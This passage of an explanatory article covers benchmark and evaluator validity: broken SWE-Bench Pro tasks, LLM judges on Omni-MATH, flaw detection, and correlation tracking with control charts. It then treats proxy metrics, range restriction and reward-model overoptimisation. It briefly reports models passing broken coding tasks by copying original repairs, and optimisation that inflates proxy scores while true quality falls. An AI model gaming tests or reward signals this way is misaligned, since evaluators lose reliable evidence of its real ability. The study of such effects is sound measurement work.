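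The choice of tasks also limits the 59.4% to the difficult part of the benchmark, and the audit doesn't support applying it to all 500 tasks. The tasks that o3 solved reliably are less likely to have tests that reject correct repairs, since o3's repairs passed them.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found far less memorisation there. Those checks could not show whether the benchmark's tests graded repairs correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

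The post presents the SWE-Bench Pro audit as a follow-up to the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had not stalled, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that a grader is sound.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both figures exclude any broken tasks among the 445 the filter did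 not flag.

Unlike the February audit, this one also looked for tests that were too lenient. The two reviews differed most on these tests. The agents found them in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4%.

The top score is 80.3% even though about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. This is partly because some of the broken tasks have lenient tests, which a model can pass easily. The table shows the highest honest score under two assumptions, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

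| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks with lenient tests (approximate) | 30 | 69 |
| Highest honest score if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Highest honest score if only the lenient ones can be passed | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Even on the more generous assumption, 80.3% exceeds the implied ceiling by 26 tasks by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers'. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions. They may have guessed the missing requirement or inferred it from nearby code, and Cursor's study found that some models had copied the original repair. A score above the implied ceiling is a reason to read the passing runs on broken tasks, where undeserved passes are most likely.

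### When the judge is the limit

On benchmarks that use an LLM judge, scores can also stall because the judge fails to recognise correct answers. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), Ballon, Algaba and colleagues studied this on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The benchmark comes with its own judge, Omni-Judge, a small model trained to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

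A mathematician first reviewed every problem, edited 647 and set aside 247 that the judge could not grade properly, for example because they asked for a proof or referred to a missing picture. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the same answers.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
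| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with one judge and first with the other. The judges also differed more on harder problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3.3 points lower than the other judge did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter.

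Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases that remained after excluding those where the benchmark was at fault. Most of its errors were failures to recognize that two expressions were equal. In one case the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

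The 96.4% is the share of disagreements that Omni-Judge got wrong, not its error rate on all answers. The judges disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge's overall error rate is about 7%, plus any mistakes that both judges made. Its errors ran in both directions. GPT-5's two scores differ by only about one point, or 44 answers, so Omni-Judge rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted nearly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. An auditor who compared only the two scores would have missed most of these disagreements.

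Even with a better judge, faults in the problems and reference answers still prevented a perfect score. The mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers in their sample of 100. One problem had infinitely many solutions, but its reference answer listed only four, so GPT-5 mini, as instructed, rejected GPT-5's complete answer. Another 61 problems had originally come with a picture. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that information was missing, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Models will keep losing these points even as they get better at detecting such faults.

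A judge with a reference answer can grade a more capable model well, although the paper's title suggests that the judge must be equally capable. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, graded GPT-5's answers well because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem. Without a reference, the judge needs to be more capable. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with a plain prompt did no better than chance at choosing the better answer in difficult pairs, although smaller models trained to judge did much better than the same models without that training.

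In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) argues that the program Lean can check any mathematical proof written in its formal language, so a judge only has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

Auditors who have kept the models' answers can test with little extra work whether the judge is limiting the scores. They grade the answers again with a different judge and have experts label a sample of the answers on which the two judges disagree. If the scores rise and the experts agree with the new judge, the old one was holding the scores down. This test won't expose errors that both judges make, as the case of the missing pictures shows.

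### Finding faulty tasks by statistics

Reading through the failures takes a long time on a benchmark with thousands of questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses patterns in past results to decide which questions experts should read first.

Their method starts from the assumption that a benchmark measures one ability, as people imply when they summarise it with an average score. Under a standard model from educational testing, called the Rasch model,

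probability of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A more able model is then more likely to answer every question correctly, whatever its difficulty. It follows that results on any two sound questions should be positively correlated, and so should the results on one question and the total score. If weak models tend to pass a question that strong models fail, something is probably wrong with it.

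One such question, from GSM8K, asked for the price of some ice creams. The grading script accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that followed the question's price format lost the point. Another, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asked for an unflattering character, a scheming "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology company. Models that took "bird" literally wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores as a result.

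Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. For every benchmark, they ranked the questions by how weakly each correlated with the rest and had reviewers read the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had real flaws. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier manual revision had missed.

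In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and in 28 of those the grading was at fault, not the question or its answer. Such errors can greatly change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before an earlier revision and second from the top afterwards.

Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training make similar mistakes and add little information. The method therefore can't be used on many new or expensive agent benchmarks, which may have results from only a dozen models. A question can correlate weakly with the others because it measures a different skill, so an expert has to read each flagged question before anyone removes it.

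Correlations also can't help auditors check a question that every model passes or every model fails, because its results don't vary. For example, the method would miss a test that requires an unstated function name if no model has ever passed it. On a saturated benchmark, it would miss flaws in most of the questions that models pass, because every model passes them.

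## How is the link between score and real outcome tracked over time?

A team can track the link between score and real outcome by having people label some outputs at regular intervals and measuring how well the evaluator's scores agree with those labels. This check needs repeating because the evaluator can change, the outputs it scores can change, and people can start aiming for high scores. The team can't detect these changes from the scores alone, which may keep rising while their correlation with true quality falls.

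### What to correlate

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that is close to 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated. Three versions are common:

- Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.
- Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores.
- Kendall's correlation takes every pair of outputs and subtracts the share that the two sets put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order.

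If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.6 means that the evaluator and the people agree on the order of 80% of pairs. The three versions usually give different values for the same data, so a team that switches between them halfway through can mistake the switch for a change in the evaluator.

The team also has to decide whether to correlate the scores of single outputs or the average scores of whole systems. In this example, three systems each give four answers, and both people and an evaluator rate each answer out of 10.

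| System | People's ratings | Average | Evaluator's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 7, 3, 9, 5 | 6 |
| B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 4, 8, 2, 6 | 5 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5, 1, 7, 3 | 4 |

The evaluator's average score for each system matches the people's average, so the correlation between the averages is 1. Across the 12 individual answers, Pearson's correlation is only 0.12. This evaluator ranks the systems correctly but is almost useless for picking out good answers.

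An evaluator can also agree with people on single answers but rank the systems wrongly. Suppose a second evaluator copies people's ratings, except that it adds three points to each of system C's answers because of a bias towards C's style. Its ratings have a correlation with people's of 0.82 across single answers but −0.5 across the systems' averages, and C moves from last place to first. Averaging can't remove a bias that affects all of one system's answers.

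A team that publishes a leaderboard needs to track how well scores agree with real outcomes across systems, while a team that uses the scores to filter outputs or train a model needs to track agreement on single outputs. Agreement across systems is harder to measure because there are usually few systems to compare. With five systems and a measured correlation of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.99.

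### A tracking scheme

The team starts with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with gold labels. It scores the set again each period and whenever someone changes the judge's model, the prompt template or the harness. The outputs and labels stay the same, so any change in agreement must come from the evaluator. For example, the provider of a hosted judge model may have updated it. LLM judges also vary from run to run, so the team needs to score the set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

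An anchor set can't show how the evaluator handles new kinds of output, so each period the team also has people label a fresh random sample of recent outputs. If agreement between the evaluator and the labellers falls on the fresh sample but not on the anchor set, the evaluator probably hasn't changed, but the outputs or the labelling may have. Mixing a few unmarked anchor outputs into each batch for labelling can show whether the labellers' standards have changed.

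The fresh sample needs both passes and fails to reveal both kinds of error. Taking half the sample from each group ensures enough of both, but the team then has to weight the results. The judge in the worked example at the start passed 260 of 1,000 answers, of which 180 were good, and failed 740, of which 20 were good. A sample of 50 passes and 50 fails would contain about 35 good passes and one good fail. Without weights, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be about 96% and its specificity about 76%, although both are 90%. Counting each sampled pass as 5.2 answers and each sampled fail as 14.8 corrects both figures.

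The team then calculates agreement separately for each segment, such as a language, a type of task or a family of models, because an evaluator can work well in one segment and fail in another. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) includes an example with BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU did little better than chance on translations from Spanish into Esperanto, but it correlated moderately with human judgements in the other direction.

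Comparing two evaluators can show which scores to check before anyone pays for labels. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) correlated automatic metrics with one another, using about 14,000 scores for each language pair. The correlation between the metric xCOMET and a GPT-4.1 judge was 0.44 for Czech to German but −0.01 for English to Bhojpuri. The near-zero correlation showed that the Bhojpuri scores needed checking, though not which evaluator was wrong. The organisers added a simpler metric for that language.

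Each segment needs enough labels of its own, so it makes sense to choose a few important segments in advance. A team that tested 20 segments at the usual 5% level would also expect one false alarm per period even if nothing had changed.

### How many labels are needed

Small samples can hide a large fall in correlation. To compare two correlations, statisticians first convert each one with a formula known as Fisher's transformation:

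f(r) = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

The converted value has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of labelled outputs. For two periods with n labels each, the test statistic is

z = (f(r₁) − f(r₂)) ÷ √(2 ÷ (n − 3)),

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose the team labels 100 outputs per period and the correlation starts at 0.80. The converted values of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 are 1.099, 0.867 and 0.693, and the standard error of a difference is 0.144. A measured fall to 0.60 would be significant, with a z of about 2.8, but a fall to 0.70 would not, with a z of about 1.6.

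Chance also affects whether the team detects a real fall. With 100 labels per period, it would detect a true fall from 0.80 to 0.60 about 80% of the time, but a true fall to 0.70 only about 36% of the time. To detect the smaller fall 80% of the time, it needs

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.231)²,

or about 300 labels per period. Here 0.231 is the difference between the converted values of 0.80 and 0.70, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of detection. At ten minutes per label, this would take 50 hours of expert time each period.

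Labelling many outputs at the start reduces the number of labels needed later, because half the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the first measurement. If the starting correlation comes from several thousand labels, its error is negligible, and about 150 labels in each later period are enough. Teams whose outputs take hours to grade can expect to detect only a large drop in the correlation. With 30 labels in each of two periods, the measured correlation would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.51 before the difference was significant.

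The formula assumes that both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve. For pass/fail verdicts, a team can instead track sensitivity and specificity, or estimate the uncertainty by recalculating the correlation on many random resamples of the labelled outputs.

### Charting the results

Testing every month for a fall in the correlation between score and outcome leads to false alarms. A team that ran 12 independent tests a year at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, reduces this risk by using a stricter limit. The team plots the correlation for each period and investigates any value more than three standard errors below the baseline. With a well-measured baseline of 0.80 and 100 labels per period, the limit is about 0.66. A stable evaluator's correlation would fall below that limit by chance about once in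 740 periods.

A control chart is good at catching sudden drops but can miss a small, lasting one. A running-sum test, also called a CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive periods:

new sum = previous sum + shortfall − 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative.

Each period, the team measures how many standard errors the correlation between score and real outcome has fallen below its baseline. It subtracts 0.5 from this shortfall, to keep ordinary variation from building up, and adds the result to a running sum. The team investigates when the sum passes a limit, often 4 or 5.

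If the correlation in the example drops to 0.70 and stays there, the shortfall is about 2.3 each period. The sum rises to 1.8, 3.6 and 5.3, passing a limit of 5 in the third period, even though the correlation never falls below the control chart's limit of 0.66. A drop to 0.75 would take seven periods to pass the same limit. Using both methods lets the team react at once to a collapse and also notice a slow decline.

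### Machine translation

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, has compared automatic metrics with human ratings since 2008. Each year, metrics and people score new translations from that year's systems. The comparisons have changed opinion about which metrics to use. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) advised researchers to stop using BLEU because neural metrics, which are trained models, were better and more robust. In the 2024 comparison, neural metrics trained for the task still performed well when the translations came from large language models.

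*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking translation systems, but older metrics that compare a translation with a reference were better at scoring individual segments, the short pieces of text that people rate. A company might therefore prefer an LLM judge for choosing between two translation systems and an older metric with references for finding bad translations in a large document.

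The 2026 task, which WMT (2026) describes as focusing on translation quality in context, measures both levels. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, explains how WMT combined them for eight priority translation directions. For single translations, the organisers used Pearson's correlation on the differences in score between translations of the same text. If people rate one translation 20 points above another, a good metric should also show a large gap. Using differences prevents a metric from getting credit merely for giving low scores to difficult texts.

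At the system level, a metric's score was its soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the metric with human ratings on how much confidence each gives that one system is better than another. If the human ratings imply 95% confidence that system A is better and the metric implies 60%, the metric scores 0.65 out of 1 for that pair. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 1 for choosing the right system. The soft version also avoids penalizing a metric heavily when human ratings barely separate two systems. A metric's final result is the average of its scores at the two levels.

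WMT's yearly labels are similar to the fresh sample in a tracking scheme, but WMT has no fixed anchor set. The languages, texts and measures of agreement have changed over the years. For instance, the 2024 comparison covered three language pairs and used pairwise accuracy at both levels. The results therefore show which metrics did best each year, but comparing a metric's 2024 and 2026 scores can't show whether it has declined.

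### Code that maintainers would accept

METR tested how well passing SWE-bench Verified predicts that a project would accept the code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project.) The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the repairs covered 95 of its 500 tasks. In METR's earlier study of 18 tasks, its own staff reviewed the code.

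Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 repairs written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers, who didn't know which repairs came from AI, accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests. Some rejected repairs had poor style, but some broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't interpret this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, which a human programmer usually would.

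People could allow for a stable gap between score and real outcome when reading the score, so it would matter less for tracking than a growing one. METR's data show the size of the gap much more clearly than whether it is growing.

| Analysis | Average gap (points) | Yearly growth of the gap (points) | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without adjusting for human repairs | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
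| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn tasks only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx tasks only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The average gap between score and real outcome is large in every row. In the main result, the 95% interval for the gap's yearly growth runs from about −1 to 20 points, which METR calls weak evidence that real usefulness has grown more slowly than the score. On the scikit-learn tasks, however, the gap appears to have shrunk over time.

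The adjustment adds uncertainty that these standard errors don't include. The sample has only 47 human repairs, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A model with 34% of its repairs accepted could therefore have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human repairs.

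METR had maintainers review 265 repairs that had passed the tests but only 31 that had failed, and it counted all other failed repairs as ones the maintainers would have rejected. The 31 failed repairs covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid repair for only one task. That suggests few false rejections, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The maintainers reviewed repairs by models from mid-2024 to late 2025 in a single study, so a gradual change in reviewers' standards is unlikely to explain the trend. A team that starts tracking late can use the same method if it has kept old outputs, instead of waiting a year for its first comparison.

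### Audit tests in schools

Schools in the United States have faced a similar problem for decades. When officials judge schools by a test, scores often rise faster than pupils' knowledge. Researchers check for this with an audit test, a second test of similar material that has few or no consequences.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, high-poverty city district that had switched commercial tests after 1986. The district reported results as grade equivalents, in which 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade. In mathematics, the median school's third-grade result fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the district switched tests and was back at 4.3 by 1990, so anyone who followed only the district's results would have seen a recovery.

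In 1990, the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its result in 1986. On an updated scale comparable with the new test's, it scored 3.7, six months lower than on the new test. Most of the recovery was therefore specific to the new test. The drop on the old test doesn't prove that pupils had learned less than in 1986, because schools were preparing for that test at the time, so the 1986 score may also have been too high.

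Pupils might have done badly on the audit test because it didn't count. The researchers therefore gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions but the same design, a few weeks after the official one. It didn't count either, but scores were within one month of the official ones, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also wrote a test that covered the new test's content in other formats, such as open-ended questions, and adjusted for its difficulty using results from other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics.

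The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did equally well on both tests. Scores on the new reading test had hardly risen since it was introduced, so there was little gain that could have been false.

A critic objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the study by Koretz and colleagues covers one unidentified district and unidentified tests. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn shortly before testing because it feared the political risk of being identified. The confidentiality prevents anyone else from checking the results against the district's records. Koretz and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

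Separate audit tests have practical drawbacks too. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that NAEP, the national survey researchers use most often for this purpose, covers only three grades and isn't given every year. Audit tests also usually have a different scale from the official test, and different pupils may be excused from them. For these reasons, researchers mostly compare trends on the two tests rather than the scores themselves.

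Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit questions inside the official test. Some would cover parts of the subject that the test normally leaves out, and others would test the usual material in an unfamiliar style. For example, one test-preparation book told pupils in Massachusetts to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 because questions on Pythagoras' theorem nearly always had whole-number answers. A question with other ratios would show whether pupils could use the theorem. If scores rise much faster on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions, the test is probably overstating progress.

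An AI benchmark could include audit tasks in the same way, using new formats or testing skills that its usual tasks leave out. The school research also suggests that once a score becomes a target, developers should measure its correlation with the real outcome again. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) concludes that validity evidence collected when little depended on a test can't justify using that test to hold schools accountable.

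### Proxy metrics in online companies

In an A/B test, an online company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't see it. Most tests are too short to measure what the company cares about most, such as whether people still use the service in six months. Companies therefore use a proxy they can measure sooner, such as clicks or visits in the first week, and check whether past changes that improved the proxy also improved the long-term outcome.

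This check correlates the effects of changes on the metric with their effects on the real outcome, because a correlation across users can mislead. Frequent visitors may both click more and stay longer, but a change that increases clicks won't necessarily make people stay. Similarly, existing models with higher scores may also have higher quality, yet a training change could raise a model's score without improving its quality.

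*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change rarely looks good in the short run and turns out to be harmful, or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

Many launches can be wrong even when short-term and long-term results agree on most decisions. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports 79% precision for the Netflix decisions, so about one in five of the changes that looked worth launching after two weeks no longer did after two months. High agreement and 79% precision can both be true if most changes were not worth launching by either measure.

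The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list often involve the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. A team that tracked only the first month would have made the wrong decision in both cases.

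Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a proxy without running some long experiments. They also warn that a proxy that worked for past experiments can become outdated, or fail once a team tries to raise it directly. Even a company with many long experiments may have a biased sample of them, because teams stop obviously harmful changes early. The company then knows much less about how well the proxy detects harm, just as METR's data provide little information about false rejections.

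Measuring the proxy and the outcome on the same people can make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain unusually keen customers, both measures rise, even if the change being tested did nothing. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, examined this in 262 past experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. He split the customers in each experiment into random halves and took the proxy from one half and the outcome from the other, so that the two did not share chance errors. When he used the same customers to make decisions and to measure the benefit, the apparent benefit of choosing a proxy by simple correlation rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

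The same problem arises when a team compares models' average scores from an evaluator with people's average ratings of the same answers. If a model happens to do unusually well on the sampled questions, both averages rise, and the evaluator looks better at ranking models than it is. The team can avoid this by taking the evaluator's scores from half of the questions and the human ratings from the other half.

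Subtracting the shared error can make it harder to choose the better proxy. Provenzano gives an example in which the true strength of the relationship with the outcome is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the measured values are 2.0 and 1.2. Removing the error gives the right values but narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the random noise from having few experiments stays the same. Choosing A as reliably as before would then take 16 times as many experiments. At Zalando, the proxies with more shared error also tended to be the better ones. In simulations based on its data, the uncorrected measure therefore put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. The correction is still useful for estimating how strong the relationship is.

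Amudala's PROXIMA is a tool for rating proxies that combines correlation with two other measures:

reliability = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F).

C is the correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moved opposite to the overall outcome. Amudala tested the method on 80 simulated experiments built from two public datasets, one on advertising and one on video recommendations. The best proxies led to the right decision 98.4% of the time, even though their fragility rate was 13% for advertising and 68% for video.

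The 98.4% is weak evidence for the tool. The change was beneficial in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments, so a company that launched every change without looking at data would have done equally well. Choosing proxies by correlation alone also led to the same decisions. The advertising experiments were random slices of a single trial, so the true effect was the same in all of them. The measured correlation of 0.42 must therefore come from the kind of shared error that Provenzano describes.

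The fragility rate also doesn't separate segments where the proxy is wrong from segments where the change has a different effect, because PROXIMA compares the proxy in each segment with the outcome for all users. If a change harms new users but helps everyone else, a proxy that correctly drops among new users counts as fragile. Comparing each segment's proxy with that segment's own outcome would show where the proxy is wrong, but it requires enough outcome data in every segment.

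## When the correlation falls, what has gone wrong?

A fall in the correlation between score and true quality has four common causes. The evaluator may have changed, the outputs may have changed, developers may have optimised their systems for the score, or the systems may have become so similar in quality that the correlation fell even though the evaluator is no less accurate. Each calls for a different response. Replacing the evaluator, for example, does little good in the last case.

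| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator changed | Score the anchor set again | Agreement falls on the same old outputs |
| The outputs changed | Label a fresh sample and split it by type of output | Agreement holds on the anchor set and on familiar types, but is low on new ones |
| Developers optimised against the score | Label outputs from before and after the optimisation | Scores rise much more than the labels do |
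| The systems became alike | Measure the spread of the gold labels and calculate the correlation it implies | The measured correlation is close to the calculated one |

Scoring the anchor set first makes sense because it needs no new labels. The hardest causes to separate are new outputs and optimisation, since optimisation also produces new kinds of output. A comparison system helps, ideally one that nobody trained or selected using the same score. If the evaluator agrees with people just as poorly on that system's answers to the same tasks, the tasks are probably the problem. If agreement is poor only on the optimised system's answers, optimisation is the more likely cause.

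### Systems that have become alike

Suppose an evaluator's score is true quality plus an error, and the typical size of the error never changes. When systems differ greatly in quality, the errors hardly affect their order. When the systems are close together, the same errors dominate, and the correlation falls. This is called range restriction, and the new correlation is

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

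where r is the old correlation and u is the new spread in true quality (its standard deviation) divided by the old one. If r is 0.90 and the spread shrinks to 30% of what it was, this gives 0.27 ÷ √0.263, or about 0.53.

If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.90 implies a typical error of 4.8 points. When the standard deviation shrinks to 3 points, the error is still 4.8, so the evaluator is as accurate as before but less useful. If the errors follow a bell curve, it would put two systems 10 points apart in the right order about 93% of the time, but two systems 3 points apart only about 67% of the time.

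If the measured correlation were 0.20 instead of 0.53, the typical error would have to be nearly 15 points, so arithmetic alone could not explain the fall. But a team needs many systems to draw that conclusion, because with only ten, a true correlation of 0.53 could easily produce a measured value from −0.15 to 0.87. Random mistakes in the gold labels also make the systems look more spread out than they are, so a team should allow for them when it calculates u.

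In 2019, WMT's organisers compared automatic translation metrics with human ratings. Across all the translation systems, the best metrics had a correlation of around 0.9 with the human ratings. But in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it reached zero or less for the top four. This seemed to suggest that metrics fail on good translations.

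In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) tested that explanation by calculating the correlation for small groups of systems with neighbouring ranks, from the worst to the best. They found no consistent link between the correlation and the quality of the systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. They suggest that the correlation may depend on how close the systems are in quality, but conclude that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics are less reliable for the best ones.

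They also found the reverse effect, in which a few very bad systems stretch the range and inflate the correlation. Removing two such systems from the 22 for English to German lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. For YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Range restriction can shrink a positive correlation but can't reduce it to zero, so YiSi-2's high figure probably came almost entirely from the two bad systems. A team that tracks a leaderboard should therefore check whether a very weak system has joined or left before investigating a change in the correlation.

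### How optimisation breaks the link

Optimising for a useful evaluator's scores can make them misleading, even if the evaluator's code and the tasks stay the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) instead of people, and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy for true quality.

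The team optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure the amount of optimisation, the team used the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

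- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. True reward rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With best-of-n sampling, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

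For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so we can calculate the best n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 when d = 2, or about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, d would be 3.16 and the gain only 0.66. These values of α and β are invented, but Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data that stopped at 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000.

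Larger reward models and more training data made the fall less severe. A reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. Subtracting the commonly used penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve true reward at any given distance.

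Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, a two-point rise in score brings only one point of quality, but quality still improves. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra words stop helping.

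The main limitation is that the "gold" reward was itself a model. The curves show how small reward models diverge from a larger one of the same design, and the two may share errors that people would notice. If so, quality as people judge it could peak earlier than the curves suggest.

### Later tests of the curves

Several later studies also used models in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured quality with GPT-4's comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. We therefore can't tell from these data which formula is right.

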